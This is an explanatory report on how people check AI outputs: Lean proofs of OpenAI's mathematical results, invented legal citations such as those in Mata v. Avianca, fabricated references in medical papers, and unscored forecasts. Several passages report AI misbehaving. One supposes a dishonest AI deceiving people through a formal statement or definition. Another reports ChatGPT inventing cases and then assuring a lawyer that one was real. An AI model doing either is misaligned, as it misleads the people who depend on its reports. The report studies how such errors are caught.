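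The site did much worse on whether its pages matched what its Lean files proved, which no kernel can check. AI agents compared the two and found 13 statements on the pages that claimed more than the files proved. They also listed about 20 smaller or less certain mismatches for later. In most of these, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition stood for. This is one small website, and AI did both the writing and the comparing. But the pattern agrees with what people have found in OpenAI's release, where the known problems with the Lean code are in what it states.

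### What people had checked by mid-November

On 12 November, five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote on Xena that people had not yet answered all four questions for many of the papers. Nothing was stopping anyone from running the outstanding tests. "It's just that people didn't do them yet", he wrote, and he expected them to pass.

After five weeks, nobody had gone through the collection systematically, although the results are important, the code is public, and the instructions for checking it are free. A Lean expert could compare many of the statements with the papers quite quickly, and much of the remaining work is computer time. People sensibly started with individual results, such as the one on the zeta function, so a reader can't assume that somebody has checked a less famous theorem on the list.

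The work published in the following days concerned other proofs. Artificial Wasteland tested its own files. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can formalise their own papers with an AI model, which more than a dozen people in Taylor's field had already done.

### When Lean checks a theorem but not the paper

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the theorem is true, but the written proof in the manuscript may still be wrong.

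*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) explains how a paper's written proof can be flawed even though Lean has accepted the formal version. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a wrong or unclear step with another argument that works. The paper still contains the flawed proof. To show that the paper is correct, somebody would have to check that the formal proof follows the written one definition by definition and step by step, which is much harder than getting Lean to accept a proof.

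Their main example is OpenAI's earlier announcement that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, have solutions that "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that the two do not correspond. Avigad and colleagues find the written proof mostly incomprehensible but see little doubt that the result is correct, and they say the Lean proof played a key role in settling this. These views are compatible, because the theorem can be true even if the written proof does not match the Lean proof.

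Mathematical prose is often ambiguous, so a faithful translator has to work out which meaning the author intended. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that doing this for every possible text is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no computer can solve in general. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it tells us little about how hard a particular text will be. A person can still read nine lines of Lean and confirm that they describe the zeta function.

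In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that people treated OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could examine the solutions. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. In his view, he doesn't know a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

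He has a point about mathematics. Avigad and colleagues similarly say that the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem adds little, because few people seriously doubted the theorem and nobody will read or reuse the proof's 13 million lines. But people who rely on AI for advice usually need to know whether the advice is correct, and most of them would not have followed the proof anyway. A company that wants to know whether its encryption is secure doesn't need the insight, provided that the formal statement describes the encryption it uses.

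### Two releases from earlier in 2026

OpenAI's First Proof attempts show what checking is like without Lean. First Proof is a set of ten research-level problems that leading experts wrote and had already solved. OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten on 14 February 2026. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), posted six days later, reports that at least five of the attempts have a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. OpenAI at first thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct too, but concluded that the proof was wrong after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the attempt.

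Six days is fast compared with the years that other errors in proofs have survived. But there were only ten problems, many specialists were watching, and people who already knew the answers could comment. The October release had 372 problems, all of them open, so nobody had a solution to compare with. The mistake also shows that OpenAI's confidence in a written proof was not a reliable check, at least with the model it had in February.

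In August OpenAI published ten more results. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on the blog of the technology company noze, lists them. Their subjects range from sphere packing in high dimensions to lattice cryptography. One result, the construction of a non-sofic group, settled an open question by showing that finite arrangements cannot approximate every countable group in a certain sense.

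The public dispute here was about credit. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio criticised OpenAI's press release for omitting two recent papers that had laid the groundwork, although he thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper. Proof checkers such as Lean check only whether a proof is valid, so they would not have detected a problem with attribution.

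### What is left for people to read

With a formal proof, a person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, instead of the whole argument.

A formal statement can be much shorter than its proof. The written proof about the zeta function is 199 pages long, and its formal statement is nine lines. Printed at 50 lines to a page, the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem would fill 260,000 pages, but a correct statement of the theorem takes two or three lines and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. For the classification of finite simple groups, the reader has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, which is as long as a book and much more technical than most, but still about 2% of the code that the statement imports.

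The reader also needs less training than one might expect. Taylor took a course in Lean in late 2025, missed several lectures, and describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. He says about ten hours of teaching were enough for him to check confidently that his papers had been formalised correctly, once AI models could write the code. The models' code was still very poor in February 2026, but it has improved a great deal since.

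But Taylor was checking his own papers, so he knew exactly what each theorem was supposed to state. Someone who checks a stranger's theorem has to understand both the subject and Lean, and few people do for the most specialised of OpenAI's results. The number of such readers limits how many statements people can check, however fast AI systems produce proofs. Adding carefully checked definitions to Mathlib would ease the problem, since every later theorem could use them without anyone having to read them again.

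This is the most favourable case so far for the verifiability reply. If the checkers are sound and a person has confirmed the statement, it hardly matters whether the AI that wrote the proof was honest, careless or trying to deceive. A dishonest AI could still deceive people through the statement or a definition, but people have been told to read those parts, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, few outputs come with a statement precise enough for this to work.

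## Invented citations in court filings and scientific papers

A reader can usually find out whether a court case or scientific paper exists with a search that takes a minute or two, whereas checking a formal statement in Lean requires knowing both the subject and the language.

AI models sometimes invent sources. A model may give a believable name, court and date for a case that never existed, or a believable title and journal for a paper that nobody wrote. Lawyers and researchers call these hallucinations. Anyone who searches for such a source will nearly always find that it doesn't exist, so the detection rate is close to 100%, and the number of invented citations caught depends almost entirely on coverage, the share of citations that someone looks up. When an invented citation appears in a finished document, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up.

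### What a check involves

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort false legal citations into five kinds, based on real court filings.

| What is wrong | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database search |
| The name belongs to one case and the reference number to another | A database search |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers |
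| The quotation is inaccurate | The full text |
| The case doesn't support the point | The full text, and some knowledge of law |

A search is less conclusive for people without a paid subscription. US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service holds them all. CourtListener, a free collection run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' test, so a failed search there is good reason to suspect a citation but does not prove it is fake. Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases, hold more, but commercial providers can charge up to $100 a query. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and one Canadian decision described the check as "a simple search on CanLII".

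Checking citations also takes more work as models improve. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The newer models cited more cases per document, and those cases were harder to verify because they were less famous.

Even so, a lawyer with a subscription to a legal database can look up every case in an ordinary brief in an afternoon. Time and expense therefore explain much less of the failure to check citations than they did for code review or mathematical proofs.

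### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of invented legal citations. He started in April 2025, after noticing while teaching that there was little data on the problem. His list had 712 decisions from around the world in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest figure, 2,334, on 23 November.

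Each entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a decision by a court or tribunal that discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the alleged AI use. Most entries involve some inference about AI. Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer, and in 321 of them Charlotin had recorded the AI tool only as "Implied". Many of the 2,334 entries record a warning, so the total is not a count of lawyers punished.

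An invented citation gets onto the list only if somebody looks it up and raises the matter. The judge must then write about it, rather than ignore it or let the party quietly withdraw the document, and Charlotin must find the decision through tips, searches or automated extraction. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

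In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, one of Charlotin's entries, the court warned a man who was representing himself but did not establish whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he has developed, and it flagged at least two inventions and several misrepresentations.

The list therefore gives no error rate. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* estimates one by dividing about 955 US entries by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which gives one in 41,000. Many of those 40 million cases involved no AI, and some never reached the stage at which lawyers cite precedents. Nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed in the rest. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered, and he may be right, but his data can't show whether he is.

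### *Mata v. Avianca*

The problem became famous through a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca, which asked a federal court in New York to dismiss it. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the injured passenger, used ChatGPT to research the reply because his firm's database subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the reply. LoDuca did not check the cases it cited, and at least six of them did not exist.

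Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the other side to produce copies. Schwartz and LoDuca submitted what looked like extracts from the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too, and the extracts cited more invented cases. Schwartz had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was.

In June 2023 Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them for standing by the opinions after they were challenged as well as for the original mistake. Charlotin's summary quotes his finding of "acts of conscious avoidance".

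Two lawyers could have caught the invented citations before filing, but one trusted the tool and the other trusted his colleague. The first people to look for the cases were on the opposing side, which stood to gain if the cases didn't exist.

Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example, with a watermarked instruction not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text into their databases, with working links to the citations inside it. They removed the text within a few days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling about another lawyer's invented citations.

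The same division of labour has since caused trouble in another case on Charlotin's list. Local counsel signed and filed a response without checking it, and it relied on an invented case as the controlling authority in Delaware. When the plaintiff challenged the citation, the defendants withdrew it without saying why. They admitted that it came from AI only when the court ordered them to explain. Judge William Matthewman made them pay legal fees and costs, among other sanctions.

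### Who files invented citations, and the reasons they give

About 60% of the US entries involve people representing themselves. In October 2026, Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries and 587 involving lawyers. Liu and colleagues report that courts have given two explanations for the self-represented cases: many of these people don't know that AI can invent cases, and they lack access to good ways of checking.

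Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* identifies the firms responsible in 114 US cases from the database, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Half were lawyers practising alone, another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up a large share of any list of lawyers' mistakes even if they checked as often as large firms. Small firms may also check less, since they have fewer junior staff and cheaper subscriptions. To compare the rates, we would need to know how many AI-assisted documents each kind of firm files.

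When judges demanded explanations, some lawyers said they had lacked time to check. Pfefferkorn summarises other explanations from reporting by 404 Media: heavy caseloads, misplaced trust in co-counsel or junior staff, illness, and caring for relatives. In many of the cases she examined, the lawyer had not understood that AI could produce false results.

Other lawyers thought their citations had already been checked. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations by itself. It did not, and nonexistent cases appeared in eight filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such trust is more understandable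 when the tool is connected to a real database. In tests that Magesh and colleagues published in 2025, AI research tools sold to lawyers still gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. Charlotin, quoted in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), considers that study outdated and the current tools much better.

People gave these explanations to judges who were deciding whether to punish them, so they probably overstate bad luck and understate indifference. Lack of time can't fully explain the missing checks, because a lawyer who saves several hours by having AI write a brief has the few minutes it takes to look up the cases it cites. More likely, many of these lawyers didn't think a check was necessary or assumed that someone or something else had done it.

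### Whether penalties and court rules helped

Penalties have become heavier. In April 2025 Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote that penalties tended to run from $1,500 to $5,000. In Vaquill AI's October 2026 count, the largest US total involving a lawyer was $110,204, from orders in one Oregon case. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months.

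The typical consequence is much milder. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1, and their median was $3,000. In an early 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, 20 of the 50 most recent decisions, most of which concerned people representing themselves, ended with only a warning.

US entries involving lawyers rose despite the penalties, from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Some courts have said that lighter sanctions failed to deter people. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited invented cases and, after being caught, filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

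But AI use was also growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers filed far more AI-assisted briefs, the number of invented citations could rise even while the average lawyer became more careful, and the database can't show whether this happened.

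Courts have also changed their rules. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring people to verify that the authorities in their filings exist and are cited accurately. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty for lawyers, and Texas has proposed one for anyone who signs a filing. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered but rejected a certification rule for AI. American lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, so these rules mostly restate an existing duty. No study has yet compared similar courts with and without such rules.

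The number of decisions now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Part of the fall is probably due to Charlotin finding many decisions late. These figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but his list held only 712 a few days before that year began. He must have added more than 200 older decisions afterwards, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also come weeks or months after the filing, so each quarter's count partly reflects how people behaved in an earlier one.

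Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues' experiment gives this explanation only mixed support. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from about 25% with early ChatGPT models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Liu and colleagues tested the default models for free users, which have changed since. Models released in 2026 could easily be better.

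If Charlotin is right, we can't infer from the fall whether lawyers check more, because fewer invented cases would reach the courts even if lawyers looked up only as many citations as before. The remaining errors would also tend to be subtler, such as a real case that doesn't support the point, which a quick search doesn't catch.

### Inventions in judges' own rulings

Some judges have issued rulings that contain invented material, even though they and their staff are supposed to be the last people to check citations. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both whether they had used AI. According to Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom*, they answered that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's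 ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's.

In both cases, lawyers in the dispute had pointed out errors in the published ruling. The judge's signature, like LoDuca's in *Mata*, was no assurance that someone had looked up the sources. A faulty ruling is more dangerous than a faulty brief because other courts may rely on it. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, uses the episode to argue for professional research tools, but the judges admitted the facts.

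Two withdrawn rulings are too few to show how often this happens. Langham (2026), writing for Maryland's bar association, includes judicial opinions among the documents that now contain invented content but gives no number.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched a whole collection of scientific papers for invented citations, including papers nobody had complained about. Nobody has searched court filings this way. The results were published in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

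The researchers used the open-access part of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research. It held 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, with 125.6 million references, or about 51 per paper. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that they used software to compare 97.1 million of these references with four databases. These were the references that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one particular paper. The researchers counted a reference as an ordinary mistake if it had the wrong identifier but matched a real publication, and as fabricated if it matched nothing in any of the databases.

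Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that 2,564 of these papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. The affected papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies and often guide treatment. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references.

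Fabricated references in scientific papers have quickly become more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they appeared in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. The timing suggests that AI is largely responsible, but the researchers could not determine the cause of any particular fabrication. Paper mills, businesses that sell fake research articles, may account for some of them.

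The true numbers are probably higher. The researchers estimated how often the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed. They also left out the 28.5 million references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could be counted only if it carried an identifier that belonged to something else or didn't exist. Topaz has called the findings "conservative underestimates".

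At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction or retraction. According to Rock-Torcivia, none of the other 1.6%, about 45 papers, was retracted because of its fabricated references or received a correction that addressed them. Publishers had had little time to react to the newest papers, which were also the most often affected, but that doesn't excuse their failure to correct any of the fabricated references in papers from 2023 and 2024.

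Topaz told ThePrint, in *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), that "most people assume someone is checking". He thinks it is unreasonable to expect peer reviewers to verify every reference. Checking 51 references at a minute each would take a reviewer most of an hour, and reviewers are usually unpaid. If one of the 51 is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

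Publishers don't have this excuse, because software can do the search when an author submits a paper. Topaz and colleagues recommend this, and also want publishers to screen papers they have already published. "The barrier is institutional, not technological", Topaz said. Some platforms have started to penalise authors instead. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors.

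Editors and judges can make the same mistake as the authors and lawyers whose work they review. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* includes a report on an editorial that editors of a higher education journal co-wrote. At least nine of the editorial's 31 references were to articles that don't exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

### Other errors that reviewers let through

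An invented reference is one of the easiest errors to confirm, but reviewers also accept papers whose formulas, tables and calculations are wrong. In their December 2025 study, *To Err Is Human*, Federico Bianchi and colleagues tried to count such errors. Experts in the study confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes that an AI checker had flagged.

The researchers drew 2,500 papers at random from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, and ignored matters of taste such as novelty or style. They then ran a second pass meant to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. About 54% of the flagged mistakes were in the mathematics.

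Most of the mistakes were minor, but for each publication, the checker flagged between 24% and 36% of papers as having at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader. One ICLR paper reported training on the first 15 million of a dataset's 30 million pairs, but the dataset had only about 0.3 million.

To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If 83.2% of the average 4.66 mistakes flagged per paper are real, and those make up 60% of all the mistakes present, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes. This figure is rough because the planted errors may have been easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Also, the experts who judged the flagged mistakes were the researchers themselves, and they used papers in which the checker had already reported something serious.

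The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise, because the number also rose when the researchers looked only at the first ten pages. AI writing tools may have contributed in the later years, but ICLR's average was already 4.1 in 2018, long before ChatGPT, so papers written entirely by people also passed peer review with several checkable mistakes each. Reviewers also had more to read, as submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

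### The effect of having an opponent

The court estimate of one in 41,000 cases includes only invented citations that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, while the medical estimate of one in 277 papers comes from a search of every paper in the collection. The gap between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that lawyers are more careful than scientists.

A fairer comparison would use a database like Charlotin's for the medical audit, listing only papers whose publisher had publicly dealt with a fabricated reference. By Rock-Torcivia's account, it would have no entries, although 2,810 of the audited papers contained fabricated references. Courts produced more than 2,300 decisions, which cover an unknown but nonzero share of the invented citations in court filings.

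An opponent's motive to check probably explains much of the difference. Lawyers read the other side's brief looking for weaknesses, and an invented case is about the best one they could find, because it removes support for the argument and damages the other side's credibility. There can also be a financial reward. An Illinois court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered fake citations in their filing. According to Bloomberg Government, opposing counsel often find the inventions, though judges sometimes find them first. Dunst, for instance, discovered five nonexistent cases in a plaintiff's motion. No source gives the proportion found by each group.

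Peer reviewers have little incentive to look up references. Editors ask them whether the research is sound and interesting, and reporting a fake reference earns them no fee and usually no public credit. A publisher that finds one in a published paper has to write a correction and faces some embarrassment. Some people do look for problems in papers, including rival researchers and the volunteers who post criticisms on the website PubPeer, but they choose which papers to examine and never look at most of them.

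Courts differ from journals in more than having opposing lawyers. A judge has to rule on the motion, often has clerks to help with the research, and can punish whoever filed it. Journal editors have weaker powers and no deadline for dealing with a complaint. A cleaner test would compare court filings that faced an opposing lawyer with filings that did not, using a search like Topaz's to find invented citations that nobody had noticed.

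Relying on opponents to catch invented citations also has drawbacks. They can find one only after it has been filed, and they or their clients pay for the search unless a court orders otherwise. Liu and colleagues cite courts that consider opposing lawyers, clerks and judges poorly placed to do this work. Opponents have no reason to correct a mistake that helps them. If the other side has no lawyer or doesn't appear, the judge may be the only person left to check.

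Most people who take advice from an AI system have no opponent who would check it. When a company commissions a market analysis from one, or a patient asks one about a drug, only that company or patient has a reason to look up the sources. They also want the answer to be right, as Schwartz and LoDuca did before they filed.

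## Forecasts that are never scored

A market analysis usually contains forecasts as well as sources. A company can look up the sources the day it receives the analysis, but it has to wait to check a forecast, and then somebody has to remember to do it. Suppose the analysis gives a rival a 70% chance of entering the market by the end of 2029. That forecast can be checked in principle, but not yet. By 2030 the managers who asked for it may have left, and the company will have acted on it years earlier.

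### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

Waiting is not enough, because most forecasts are impossible to score unless somebody prepared for it when making them. Five things have to be in place:

1. an event clear enough that people will agree on whether it happened
2. a date by which it has to happen
3. a stated probability
4. a record of the forecast that nobody alters afterwards
5. a person who goes back to the record after the date and finds out what happened

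Luke Muehlhauser studied forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes one from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." It has dates, but it doesn't say how accurate a reliable forecast must be, so one reader could call it true and another false. A version that somebody could score might read:

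*There is a 70% chance that, in 1988, the US government's forecast of the next day's high temperature in Chicago will be within 5°F of the official reading on at least 300 days. The organisers of this study will compare the two records in February 1989.*

Anyone with the two records could have settled this narrow question in an afternoon. But it covers much less than the original forecast, since a fishing crew cares about storms rather than the temperature in Chicago. A forecaster can cover more of the original meaning by adding more narrow questions, but this takes more work. Muehlhauser mentions another solution, keeping the loose wording and having a human judge decide later whether the forecast came true, but he thinks this is often too expensive.

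Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser's organisation found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, so the researchers had to guess from the trend. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would be 380 parts per million by 2000 could be checked because scientists had kept measuring the level, which was about 369 that year.

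### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no event, the most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In its simplest form it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

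Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They can change only the first term, which is zero when p = q, so they do best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Muehlhauser found that some forecasting studies had used rules without this property.

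Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 show how the score works. Around the end of 2024, 421 people made these forecasts in a survey by the AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models in a particular area.

| Area | Median probability of a rise | Did the rating rise? | Brier score |
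|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | No answer | None |

The group's three scores average 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. The fourth question has no score because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept the category and left the rating unchanged, the average would have been 0.23, which is better than saying 50% every time. If it had raised the rating, the average would have been 0.28.

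Telling a good forecaster from a bad one takes a long record. Suppose several events each have a 70% chance of happening. Ana says 70% each time, and Ben, who is overconfident, says 90%. When an event happens, Ben scores 0.01 and Ana 0.09, where lower is better. When it doesn't, Ben scores 0.81 and Ana 0.49. After one question, Ben therefore has a 70% chance of looking like the better forecaster. In the long run, Ana averages 0.21 and Ben averages 0.25, which he could match by always saying 50%.

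After ten questions, Ben is still ahead 15% of the time and level with Ana 23% of the time. Ana needs about 84 questions before her expected lead is twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much luck moves an average. These figures also hold only if the questions are independent, which OpenAI's risk ratings aren't, since one company sets them all, often for the same models.

### How rarely anyone goes back

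The best-known study of expert forecasts is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a later article by Tetlock and co-authors, describes it as the first large-scale exercise of its kind, with about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Experts had been advising governments and appearing in newspapers for generations before Tetlock's study, but nobody had scored their predictions on this scale.

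According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's project ran for almost 20 years. Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was on a scale from 0 to 10. He then scored the experts on calibration (whether things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether they gave higher probabilities to what happened than to what didn't). Because the three outcomes covered every possibility, he could also compare the experts with what he called a dart-throwing chimp, which would give each outcome a one-in-three chance.

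*Long range subjective probability*, a later paper on the same project, says that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Popular accounts often say that the chimp won. Muehlhauser reports that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance over about five years, but by less than he had assumed from hearing the claim repeated. Some of the questions looked 25 years ahead, so Tetlock's team had to wait until 2022 to score all the ones it analysed in the later paper.

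Muehlhauser wanted to avoid such a wait by scoring forecasts whose dates had already passed. He found a few earlier attempts, including one on technology forecasts from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which he had discussed in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). All had serious limitations. He considered scoring other old forecasts himself, but decided the results would probably not be worth the effort.

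Most of the old forecasts came without probabilities, which made them hard to score even when the wording was clear and the data existed. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50% confidence, but terribly if they claimed 90%. Muehlhauser also usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been hard to make.

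As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies or their funders had ever checked the forecasts. This is one researcher's impression from a 2019 search, and an outsider may have scored some of them. But the funders had the best reason to find out whether the studies had been worth the money.

Muehlhauser's own organisation had some of the same problems. Its staff included forecasts in their reports on possible grants, but they wrote them quickly and often too imprecisely for anyone to judge later, because the things that mattered most to a grant were nearly impossible to state exactly. The organisation funded research on forecasting and trained its staff in it, so organisations with less interest in the subject probably score even fewer of their forecasts.

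Forecasts for public projects should be easier to score, because a government that approves a railway usually has written estimates of its cost and ridership. In *Evaluating government spending* (2021), Britain's National Audit Office cites an internal government review of major projects worth £432 billion. Only 8% of that spending was on projects with robust plans for evaluating their effects, and 64% was on projects with no evaluation arrangements.

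When researchers do check old forecasts against results, they find large and consistent errors. In a 2002 article, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. If the errors had been honest and random, costs should have been below the forecast about as often as above it. Costs are also easier to check than benefits, because the bills record them, whereas finding out whether a road saved drivers the promised time requires a separate study.

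### Weather services and forecasting tournaments

Weather services routinely score their forecasts. A forecaster gives a probability of rain for tomorrow, an instrument records whether it rained, and a computer compares the two. One city produces 365 such forecasts a year, so telling Ana and Ben apart by their records takes a few months, or somewhat longer because the weather tends to be similar from one day to the next. Scoring takes almost no extra work, since the service needs the measurements anyway.

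Instruments don't measure political events, so a tournament's organisers have to do more work in advance. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with five teams and a control group. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions, one of which was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers avoided questions with obvious answers and scored everyone with Brier's original formula, which counts the error on both "yes" and "no" and so gives scores twice as large as those used in this report.

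The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Its best performers became known as superforecasters, and they are now the usual human benchmark for AI forecasters. Most of the project's forecasts covered only the next one to six months, according to Muehlhauser, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone can predict the next decade.

In both settings, the forecasters know that someone will score them, and the scoring doesn't depend on that person's curiosity or courage. But a consultant who checks the forecasts in a client's five-year plan has to find the time, and may have to tell a senior colleague that the colleague was wrong.

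### Published predictions about AI

Some people who write about the future of AI have started to grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and publicly grades the previous ones. Of 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It also claims that most year-ahead commentary on AI is never checked. That is plausible, but the report gives no count, and the claim makes the report look good. Because the predictions have no probabilities attached, the 48% hit rate has the problem Muehlhauser described. A good forecaster who likes bold predictions could have the same hit rate as a poor one who thought every prediction nearly certain.

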